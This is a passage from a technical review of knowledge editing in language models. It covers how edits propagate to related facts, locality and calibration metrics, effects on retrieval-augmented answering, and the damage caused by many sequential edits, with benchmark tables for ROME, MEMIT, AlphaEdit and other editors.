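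Some edits are consistent with many possible worlds. If an edit states that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is unclear which world that is here, so nobody can say what probability the edited model should assign to Obama being American. Edits that only deny something have the same problem, since stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is not French leaves open which language it is.

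Standard edits partly avoid this by naming the new object, but their consequences can still be ambiguous. One common example places Seattle's Space Needle in London. Somebody may have moved it there or built it there originally, and these two histories imply different things about Seattle.

An edit gives a model a new claim without a source or evidence. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want both. Developers who edit a model's weights want it to accept the change, while a chatbot should resist some of its users' false claims. Editing tests rarely specify whether the model should accept or resist the new claim. This matters for the earlier experiments in which edited models returned to the old answer under questioning, because most of those edits were false and the models had plenty of evidence against them.

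Deciding what else should change is hardest for extreme edits. If the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Real updates are easier because an event such as a change of prime minister has a date and a cause, and news reports describe much of what follows. That is a good reason to test editing on real changes.

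Belief revision assumes an agent with one set of beliefs. But language models learn from the text of many authors, and some researchers think they imitate whichever author fits the context. If so, an edit might change one simulated author's answers but not another's. Other researchers treat models as databases, which don't aim to stay consistent. On that view, the people who maintain the model have to enter every consequence themselves. Chat training pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, which makes them more like agents, but nobody knows by how much.

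When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to reproduce its training text. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few gradient steps on one sentence would trigger rational revision, even in a model capable of it, because these steps resemble ordinary next-token training, which uses fixed data and never requires a model to revise anything. They do mention one contrary finding, that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable.

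Tests of what else should change after an edit can be hard to label. Experts could reasonably disagree about how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous, given that it is a vertebrate, and averaging their answers may produce a number that none of them holds. Even basic test facts can be unclear. CounterFact has a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession with "actor" as the answer, but a Google search listed 13 professions for him. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) points out that fixed sets of prompts miss effects on more distant facts, while a full knowledge graph can contain billions of triples, too many to check. Updating a model consistently is also computationally hard, and an agent has other things to do.

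### A made-up world with an exact answer key

Hase and colleagues then built a world simple enough for these questions to have exact answers. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and kept ten relations, arranged in five pairs. In each pair, an upstream fact makes certain downstream facts more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation.

The researchers generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from this world, covering 100,000 facts. They deliberately made it noisy. Each fact had ten plain statements, and at least six of them gave the true object. Other sentences used "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false". The researchers then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the corpus, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

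A Bayesian reasoner received the same corpus and the same edits. For a basic fact, it starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object and adds the observations in the corpus. If c_o is the number of times object o appears for subject s and relation r, and there are K possible objects, then

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + c_o}{K + \sum_{o'} c_{o'}}$$

An edit counts as further observations of the new object, just enough to raise its probability to at least 95%. The reasoner then works out the downstream fact by averaging over the possible upstream ones:

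$$P(o_d \mid s, r_d) = \sum_{o_u} P(o_d \mid r_d, r_u, o_u)\,P(o_u \mid s, r_u)$$

Here u marks the upstream relation and object, and d the downstream ones.

One edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied, from an institution that the data call "scions" to San Salvador University. Suppose for illustration that there are only four possible institutions and that the corpus has ten sentences about her education, none of which names San Salvador. Its probability before the edit is 1/14, or about 7%. With 246 added observations it becomes 247/260, which is exactly 95%. Now suppose that 28% of people educated at San Salvador are politicians, compared with 8% of those educated elsewhere. The probability that Coates is a politician is then

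$$0.95 \times 0.28 + 0.05 \times 0.08 = 0.27$$

The counts and shares are invented, but 95% and 27% are the reasoner's actual targets in this case. Her most likely occupation changes from "Hollywood producer" to "politician". The edited language model learned the new university but didn't change the occupation.

The researchers edited the model by fine-tuning a rank-one LoRA update for 40 steps, a method similar to ROME. They generated 5,000 test cases. For edits that should have changed a downstream answer, the table gives the percentage of the model's answers that matched the reasoner's most likely answer.

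| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| Downstream fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| Same relation, different subject | 91 | 90 |
| Different relation and subject | 98 | 98 |

The drop from 97% to 1% means that the edits changed almost none of the model's downstream answers, not that they severely damaged the model. The correct answer changes in all these cases, so a model that kept its old answers would score close to zero. Over all edits, including those that left the correct downstream answers unchanged, downstream accuracy fell from 93% to 76%. When the edit corrected a fact that the model had failed to memorise, downstream accuracy fell from 100% to 97%, because the other answers already fitted the correction.

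The experiment used one small model and one editing method, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. Their model was also incoherent before editing, so editing can't have caused all the incoherence they measured. The probability it gave to an object should equal the probability it gave to "true" for the full statement, but these differed by 0.40 on average before editing and 0.52 afterwards. Its errors on statements joined by "and" averaged 0.34 both before and after.

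The answer key is also open to question. Under the researchers' assumptions, the reasoner uses the corpus's sentences about Coates's own occupation only as evidence about people with her education. In ordinary life, someone who knew Coates as a Hollywood producer and learned that she had studied in San Salvador would not conclude that she was probably a politician. An exact key is possible here only because the researchers decided which facts depend on which, and they note that other Bayesian models were possible.

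### Ripple effects in real models

Tests on real models mostly cover consequences that seem certain rather than probabilities. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and built RippleEdits to measure them. Its edits consist of 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones.

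Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Logical generalisation tests whether the model now gives Prince as Carminowe's sibling. A composition question may be about the profession of Prince's sibling, which requires a fact about Carminowe. Another may be about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which requires the model to first identify the founder as Prince. Further questions test whether the edit holds when Prince's full name is used, and whether the model still gives Tyka Nelson as his sister and the same person as his mother.

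Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, so ignorance of the other facts doesn't explain the failures. Average accuracy for MEND, ROME and MEMIT still ranged from 38% to 66%. Questions that used the subject's full name caused little trouble. Questions about an edit's logical consequences were much harder, especially for popular subjects, which have more connected facts. On these questions, ROME's accuracy with GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

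Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, beating ROME by an average of 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA model. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to that model, 20.5% repeated the old answer, 45% declined to answer and 34.5% gave a wrong object or unrelated text. Unlike the edits in Hase and colleagues' experiment, these edits had therefore affected neighbouring facts, but often in the wrong way.

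Newer editors have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, for 100 edits about popular subjects, AlphaEdit's accuracy was 21.0% on questions about logical consequences and 48.2% on questions that needed a fact about the new object. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and SUIT's own method all scored zero on questions that identified the subject indirectly, with a phrase such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

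Locate-then-edit methods should do poorly on those indirect questions, because they tie the new fact to the hidden state at the subject's name, which isn't in the prompt. But in Cohen and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL answered 38% of them after ROME edits and 39% after MEMIT edits, so the zeros may partly reflect which questions remained after filtering. Filtering also matters in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), where between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed the benchmark's check, depending on the condition, so each score covers a different set of edits.

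Longer chains make things worse. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance falls as the number of reasoning steps grows.

*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 311,142 entries from 25 fields. Its generalisation questions combine rewordings, reversed relations and chains of facts. For example, one edit states that the meteorite Alkali was found in Nevada, and the model must then give the lowest temperature ever recorded where Alkali was found. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. SERAC stores edits in a memory and sends relevant prompts to a small second model.

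| Editor | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

The scoring is lenient. For most questions, each token of the answer only has to be among the model's five most likely, which explains how the unedited model reaches 51.8%. Even with this scoring, ROME and GRACE add nothing to generalisation, and AlphaEdit adds 3.3 points. The locate-then-edit methods do better on GPT-J, with ROME adding 12.3 points and AlphaEdit 10.9.

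IKE and SERAC had an advantage because both had practice with this type of question. IKE's prompt included many examples from UniEdit's training set, and SERAC was trained on that set. Fine-tuning had no practice examples and still gained 17.2 points. Where the model didn't know the other facts in a chain, Chen and colleagues temporarily edited those in as well. That rules out the model's earlier lack of knowledge as the reason for a wrong answer, but it also means a weak editor has to succeed several times to get one answer right.

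In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) tried to generate the answer key automatically. Their software searches a knowledge graph for rules, and a language model turns these into questions. In one example, the edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. A rule that spouses share a citizenship implies that her husband should be Australian too.

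That is only a weak tendency. Many couples have different nationalities, so a model could sensibly leave the husband British. The benchmark's grading treats a probable consequence as certain, which is the labelling problem that Hase and colleagues described.

Models scored up to 24 points lower on the consequences of edited facts than on the facts themselves. The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 on edited facts and 0.5 on consequences, measured by word overlap on a scale of 100. But the tests used only GPT-2 models, which scored badly even on the edited facts. An editing method called Knowledge Neurons scored higher on consequences (14.3) than on the edits themselves (1.3). If the edits mostly failed, correct answers about their consequences must have come from something else, so the benchmark seems to measure more than how far an edit spreads.

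### How confident an edited model should be

In the Bayesian experiment, the edit had a target probability of about 95%. Ordinary edits have no such target, and the editor raises the new answer's probability until it is the most likely one, regardless of how much confidence the evidence would justify.

*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence, the probability a model gives to its answer, with accuracy in ten models after edits with ROME, MEND and IKE. Its miscalibration score amounts to average confidence minus average accuracy, so a negative score means the model is right more often than its probabilities suggest.

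After ROME edits, Llama 3.2 3B answered 67.3% of reworded prompts from Wiki-CounterFact correctly, but its average confidence was about 52%, giving a miscalibration score of −15.7 points. The unedited model's score was −3.1. ROME lowered the score for all ten models, by amounts ranging from less than one point to more than 20. MEND's results were erratic. IKE also made most models underconfident, so the effect isn't limited to weight edits.

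Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing stops once the new answer is the most probable one, which leaves its probability lower than its accuracy warrants. A help desk that forwards low-confidence answers to staff would then forward many correct ones. Chat training makes models overconfident, so the two errors partly cancel in edited chat models.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers asked for true answers before the edit and, afterwards, for the false ones they had inserted, so accuracy and difficulty changed along with the editing. The two unedited Qwen models scored 0% on the true answers, probably because of the answer format, so their large shifts are hard to trust.

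Token probabilities may also be the wrong measure of a model's confidence. Hase and colleagues describe a model that is 80% sure of the title of Beyoncé's latest album. The model could give the title a probability of 80%, or it could give a probability near 100% to a statement that it is "80% sure" of the title. An edit that raises the title's probability might not change the confidence the model states.

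### How much of the failure belongs to editing?

Models also miss consequences of facts they learn through ordinary fine-tuning, so it would be unfair to blame editing for the consequences that both methods miss. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes models that learn from fine-tuning that B's mother is A but can't say who A's son is. Models generally do better when the same information is in the prompt.

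*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tested models on 75 invented news items with 375 questions about what follows from them. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The study used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest struggled even when the news was in the prompt. Models with 3 billion or more parameters answered well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. They could reason from the news, but fine-tuning hadn't stored it in a form they could reason with.

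*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) traces this gap to the model storing the fact in the wrong place for the steps that need it. A fine-tuned model may have memorised which country Sydney is in and still fail to name that country's capital. Moving the memorised representation to a different layer improved such answers without further training.

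A model retrained from scratch can get the consequences of a changed fact right without deriving them, because its training text may state them outright. Hase and colleagues' model answered 97% of the downstream questions correctly before editing, but its corpus had stated those answers. Similarly, newspapers report who a new president's spouse and vice-president are after an election, so a model retrained on real text can memorise them separately. An editor that receives only the president's name has a harder task, so comparing it with retraining may be unfair.

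UniEdit gives a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from the model's reasoning and how much from the editing method. With the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 gained 37.7 points in generalisation over the unedited model. Fine-tuning achieved 46% of that gain and AlphaEdit 9%. The model can evidently produce most of these answers, so its reasoning explains little of the shortfall here. Even plain fine-tuning loses about half of the gain, and locate-then-edit methods such as AlphaEdit lose most of the rest too. The worked examples somewhat inflate the 37.7-point gain, so these percentages probably understate both methods.

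If models don't derive the consequences of a stored fact, researchers can store those consequences too. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that follow from it. Park, Zhang and Tanaka instead have the model write questions and answers about news in its prompt, then fine-tune it on them with the news removed. For the larger models, this nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding, with smaller gains in the other subjects.

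The format of the training text mattered a great deal. When the researchers put the news item before each question and answer, the model learned almost nothing, probably because it could find the answer in the news item without storing it. Having the model write the consequences also means relying on it to infer correctly what follows from the news. That is safe for addiplication, because it has a definition, but much less safe for Darrieux's childhood.

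## What should stay the same, and what the usual tests of it miss

An edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English should leave almost everything else in the model unchanged. Locality tests check this on a sample of facts. Doubtful cases, such as whether Darrieux still grew up in France, are no use because a changed answer could be either damage or a correct consequence of the edit. Test designers therefore pick facts that clearly don't depend on the edit, but they have many such facts to choose from, and their choice affects the score.

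### Choosing the unrelated facts

Chen and colleagues sort test facts by whether they share the edit's subject, relation or object. By their count, CounterFact covers only facts with the same relation, such as Montesquieu's mother tongue when the edit changes someone else's. For UniEdit, they started each locality question from the edit's subject, relation or object, or from a random entity. They also test whether a model forgets the other right answers when a question has several.

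Facts about the edited subject seem to be the most vulnerable to damage from an edit. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and tested each on one other fact about the same subject and one unrelated fact. For an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump, the same-subject fact might be that Washington is the US capital, and the unrelated fact that Bill Gates founded Microsoft. Constrained fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and AlphaEdit all damaged the same-subject facts more than the unrelated ones. This is probably because one hidden state carries many attributes of a subject, so changing it to edit one attribute disturbs the others. Zhang and colleagues' own editor, DiKE, trains a small network to separate the part of that state that concerns the edited relation from the rest,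 and then changes only that part.

Other tests define what should stay the same differently. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the same presidential edit and protects the country's capital, currency, language and continent, which are close enough to the edit to be at risk but don't depend on it. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), which is about editing whole passages of text into a model, tests locality on related Wikipedia documents, random documents and separate fact triples. Its related documents exclude any that contain the same pair of entity and relation as the edit, but not those that state a consequence of the edit in other terms.

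### An early warning

When the edited fact is about Darrieux, CounterFact's locality prompts ask about other people, such as Montesquieu, and never mention her. ROME attaches the new fact to the hidden state at the edited subject's name, so a prompt without that name doesn't trigger the edit at full strength.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found side effects that the usual tests miss. They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". CounterFact can't detect this because it compares only the old and new answers.

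Their test, CounterFact+, puts a statement of the edit before each neighbourhood prompt, so the model reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before completing the prompt about Montesquieu. The table shows how often GPT-J, after a single edit, still gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer on these prompts.

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
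| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also loses 20 points, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. ROME loses 46 and MEMIT 42, so repetition accounts for less than half of their decline. Constrained fine-tuning scored no better than the other methods on the old test. It scores best on the new one but does worse on paraphrases.

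To catch changes in words like "Vatican", Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the whole distribution over the next word w before the edit, P, with the distribution after it, P\*:

$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^{*}(w)}$$

The figure is zero if nothing has changed. Adding the edit sentence multiplied it by about eleven for MEMIT and five for ROME, compared with 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning.

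### An unchanged score on a changed model

The formal definition of locality compares the edited model with the original, but most tests compare the edited model with an answer key. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* raises three objections to using an answer key.

The answer key may not match what the model said before the edit. When an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, a judge model found that only about 33% of its answers agreed with the key. For CounterFact the figure was 51%. Even when Llama agreed with ZsRE's key, it produced the exact expected string only 0.5% of the time. For example, "MIT" fails if the key has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". To avoid the same problem, *SUIT* scores ZsRE locality against the first few tokens of the model's own reply before the edit.

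The second objection is that the score partly measures which words usually follow one another. Once a tester has supplied "Massachusetts", a model will predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Under teacher forcing, Llama got 40.6% of the answer tokens right where it agreed with ZsRE's key and 37.6% where it didn't, so the score hardly depends on whether the model knows the fact. CounterFact, which compares two probabilities, has a milder form of this problem. The corresponding figures are 97.6% and 81.2%.

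Finally, marking answers only as right or wrong is a coarse test. It can miss large changes in a model's behaviour that haven't yet flipped an answer, and it can register a flip caused by a trivial change in wording.

The proposed replacement needs no answer key. It feeds the same question to the original model θ and the edited model θ\*, and takes the k tokens that each considers most likely to come next. With S_k for that set, the score for a question q is the share the two sets have in common:

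$$\text{Overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^{*})|}{k}$$

If four of the original five most likely tokens are still among the top five, the score is 80%. With k = 1, the score shows only whether the most likely next token is the same.

To compare the old and new measures, the researchers made 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch and varied λ, the factor that sets how strongly MEMIT preserves old associations, from 1.5 million to 150. On ZsRE, the share of questions whose most likely token stayed the same fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. The old token score rose from 39.4% to 42.9% and was always above the unedited model's 38.5%. The next table shows results for some of the ten editors in the main comparison, again on Llama 3 with 2,000 ZsRE edits in one batch.

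| Editor | Edit success | Old locality score | Same most likely token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 40.6 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 71.0 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

AdaEdit and PMET have the best old scores of the ten editors but are among the three that changed the model most. RLEdit is within two points of the unedited model on the old score, but its most likely next token almost never matches the unedited model's. (RLEdit is meant for sequential edits, so one large batch may not suit it.) The old measures also ranked the editors in almost unrelated orders on CounterFact and ZsRE. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two datasets averaged 0.10 for the old measures and 0.82 for the new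 ones.

But a changed first token doesn't always mean a changed fact. The unedited Llama gave ZsRE's exact string in 0.2% of cases and the MEMIT-edited one in about 5%, which suggests that the model learned the dataset's short answer style from the edits. A model that used to begin "The actor who" and now begins with the actor's name would fail this test even if its reply stated the same fact. CounterFact's prompts are mostly unfinished sentences, which leave less room for differences in style, and there the most likely token stayed the same after MEMIT edits for 76.8% of prompts. The last column therefore probably overstates the damage on ZsRE. The paper acknowledges that looking only at the token after the question misses longer continuations.

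The experiment with λ is also a little circular. MEMIT's preservation term penalises changes in a layer's output, so a measure of change in the model's output will naturally follow that term. CounterFact's comparison also changed with λ in the other two models, falling from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. The case against ZsRE's locality score is much stronger than that against CounterFact's.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also test inputs that correspond to no text. They add random noise to the vectors that represent a prompt's words, feed the result to the original and the edited model, and compare the final hidden states. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the average cosine similarity was 0.83 on these noisy inputs and 0.74 on ordinary CounterFact prompts (1 would mean the same direction). *Beyond Local Edits* presents these figures as a sharp drop from edit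 success scores above 90%, but a cosine and a success rate aren't on the same scale, and nobody knows how low the cosine must fall before a user would notice. Penalizing hidden-state changes on the noisy inputs during editing did raise AlphaEdit's ordinary CounterFact locality from 77.2% to 80.0%, so these inputs seem to carry some information about real facts.

### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

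All these tests look for damage after the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, try to say beforehand where it will occur. Their measure, CLaRE, runs the unedited model on two facts, reads the hidden state h at the last token of each subject in the last of the layers thought to store facts, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{\langle h_i, h_j\rangle}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

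ROME's formula gives a reason to expect this to work, since an edit changes another subject's output more when the two keys are alike.

Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models, they took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an untouched one and applied five locate-then-edit methods. They then measured how much the next-token scores for the untouched fact changed, and how much the log-probability of its original answer changed. CLaRE's rank correlation with these changes was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an earlier method that compares the gradients of two facts. The earlier method also has to store a full gradient for every fact, about 32 gigabytes for Llama 3, whereas CLaRE stores 16 kilobytes.

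Facts with a similarity below about 0.7 hardly changed, but above that the changes grew quickly. Linked facts may have no connection that a person would recognize. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of the collection, and Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial are also among the five most entangled facts. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects. A locality test built from the edited subject or its relation would miss many of these links.

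The correlations may overstate how well the method works. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of damage from AlphaEdit, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation above what randomly chosen pairs would give. For Llama 3, the correlations for the same kind of change are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results but only 0.62 to 0.71 in the layer-by-layer analysis, which uses what they describe as the same pairs.

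High similarity between two facts signals a risk that editing one will change the other, but it doesn't guarantee it. When an edit moved Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, Stockholm's log-probability as the capital of Sweden changed by just 0.07, despite a similarity of 0.88. Other changes that Baser and colleagues list as minimal look less harmless. After an edit to Germany's official language, the log-probability of Polish as Poland's language changed by 1.43, which is a factor of about four in probability if the logarithms are natural. CLaRE's obvious application is choosing which facts to protect during an edit, but no editor uses it that way yet, so it remains a diagnostic.

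### Deciding which document to believe

Locality tests check a model's facts using prompts with little or no other text. Many deployed models also receive documents from a search system, and must choose between a document and their own memory when the two disagree. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) notes that unedited models already choose inconsistently, sometimes favouring memory and sometimes any coherent text. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether editing makes these choices worse for unedited facts.

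Take an untouched question q and a document c. Let y_mem be the answer that the unedited model gives without any document, and y_alt a competing answer. The measure is the log odds between them:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c)$$

Suppose the question is about Montesquieu's mother tongue and the document gives it as Italian. If the model assigns 0.6 to "Italian" and 0.2 to "French", M is log 3, or about 1.1, and the model favours the document's answer. For the analysis, Anand reverses the sign where necessary so that a positive value always favours the document's answer, and calls the result A. The question, the document and both answers stay fixed, so any change in A comes from the edits.

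Each question came with four kinds of document. One agreed with the model's memory, and the other three gave the same competing answer: one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one with an unsupported appeal to authority. A model that judges evidence well follows the update and rejects the other two, so a single rate of how often it followed the documents would combine improvement with harm.

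Anand applied 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. No test question shared a subject with an edit. Of 500 candidate questions, Anand kept the 174 that the unedited model answered correctly and confidently under three prompt templates.

**The average can hide the effect.** If four questions have A at −15, −5, 5 and 15 before editing, and −7, −2, 2 and 7 afterwards, the mean is zero both times, but the gap between documents the model firmly rejects and those it firmly accepts has roughly halved. Something similar happened in a pilot with LoRA. On plain false claims, the mean of A moved by only −2.70 and the median by −6.06, because some strongly negative values rose while others fell. The standard deviation dropped from 12.08 to 5.56. The model also followed a larger share of documents, which would look like growing trust in them, even though the typical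 question had moved the other way.

A narrower spread does no harm by itself. If every margin shrinks by half, the model still makes the same choices in the same order of confidence. Anand therefore also used a risk-coverage curve, which assumes that a system may decline to answer when it is unsure. Anand ranked decisions by the size of A and plotted the error rate (the risk) among the most confident 10%, then 20% and so on (the coverage). If a model makes two mistakes in ten decisions, the risk stays at zero up to 80% coverage when those are its two least confident decisions, but starts at 100% when they are its two most confident. The area under the curve, AURC, is larger when confident decisions are more often wrong, and it changes only if editing reorders the decisions.

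The table shows results after 1,000 edits. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The spread is the standard deviation of A on plain false claims, relative to the unedited model.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
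| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 39.23 | 0.460 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, unchanged, but the spread fell by 36% and the AURC rose about twenty times as much as under random noise. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, a far larger increase than across all decisions. Gentle LoRA made the model more stubborn, while MEMIT made it slightly more credulous, and both made it worse at telling good documents from bad.

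**Noise controls.** Anand tested whether any damage to the weights would have the same effect by adding random noise to the same layers, first at the size of the real update and then at five levels of severity. The most severe noise raised the AURC by 0.088, less than MEMIT did, even though it cut MMLU to 0.3725, compared with 0.6050 under MEMIT. A different amount of noise, which hurt MMLU somewhat more than MEMIT had, reproduced most of MEMIT's shift in the median but almost none of its narrowing of the spread.

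These controls support the MEMIT result better than the headline one. Gentle LoRA tripled the model's perplexity, so it did damage the model. The worst noise brought perplexity to a similar level, 25.97, and caused about four fifths as much harm as gentle LoRA did. Ordinary damage therefore explains almost none of gentle LoRA's effect if damage is measured by MMLU, but most of it if measured by perplexity. The unchanged MMLU score is also less precise than its four decimal places suggest. All the reported scores are multiples of 0.0025, which points to a sample of about 400 questions, so the test could easily miss a difference of a point or two.

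Another control trained the model towards a different fact's answer in each edit. After 100 edits, it narrowed the spread as much as aggressive LoRA did, so Anand treats the narrowing under aggressive LoRA as a side effect of fine-tuning and not of the new facts. After 1,000 edits, the control had wrecked the model and could no longer be used to separate the two explanations. Anand reports no such control for gentle LoRA, so it is unclear whether other fine-tuning of the same strength would have the same effect.

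MEMIT's effect came from its five edited layers together. Applying any one layer's change alone left the spread within 3% of normal, and removing any one layer's change from the full edit undid only about half the narrowing.

Anand then tested the model with real retrieval, using a small collection that held a correct, an outdated and an adversarial document for each question, plus 600 distractors. A search system picked three documents per question, and every version of the model received the same three. Accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 45.4% after MEMIT and 47.1% after gentle LoRA. This test doesn't use log odds, so it addresses the worry that a forced choice between two strings is a poor guide to free answers. But the search returned all three competing documents for every question, by design, and a normal collection would contain far fewer conflicts, so the fall of 12 to 14 points is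 best treated as a stress-test figure.

Across five versions of the model, the rise in AURC correctly predicted how they ranked by accuracy. It was less useful for single questions. For gentle LoRA, the margin after editing helped to predict which answers would fail, but for MEMIT it was a worse predictor than the model's confidence before editing.

The effect also appeared with reworded questions, with ZsRE facts (only 66 questions) and with Mistral 7B. On Mistral, three runs with the same 1,000 edits in different orders raised the AURC by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. Each increase was more than ten times the largest noise result, so there is little doubt that the effect exists there, but the runs vary too much to give a reliable estimate of its size. The work comes from a single author. It covers two models of about 7 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence of how badly editing would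 affect larger models.

### Destroyed models that pass the tests

AlphaEdit's MMLU score of 0.2750 in the table is close to the 0.25 that guessing would give. Anand tested five model-editor pairs, with each editor at its published settings, and three fell to chance level after 1,000 edits: AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral (0.2425) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (0.2125). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout and locality looked normal. The perfect success score is less surprising if it is CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities.

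This is strong evidence against reporting edit success and locality without a test of general ability, but weaker evidence against the editors themselves, because the results changed with the order and batch size of the edits. Qwen scored 0.2450 and 0.5175 after AlphaEdit made the same edits in two other orders, 0.5750 with batches of 200 edits, and 0.2275 with batches of 50. Anand also used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect existing knowledge. This saved computing time but gave both editors less protection than their published settings provide.

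## Damage from many edits, and edits lost in later training

Anyone who keeps a model up to date by editing its weights will make many edits in sequence. Estimates of how many edits a model can take range from fewer than ten to at least 20,000, depending on the method, the model and what the researchers measured. The edits also have to last through later training, because developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting its facts.

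### A limit of a few dozen edits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested how sequential editing affects abilities unrelated to the edited facts. They applied seven editors, one fact at a time, to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models. They then gave the models standard tests of knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and reading. The table shows MMLU scores in per cent for Llama 2 7B without chat training, which scored 45.9 before any edits.

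| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge Neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 45.7 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.7 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
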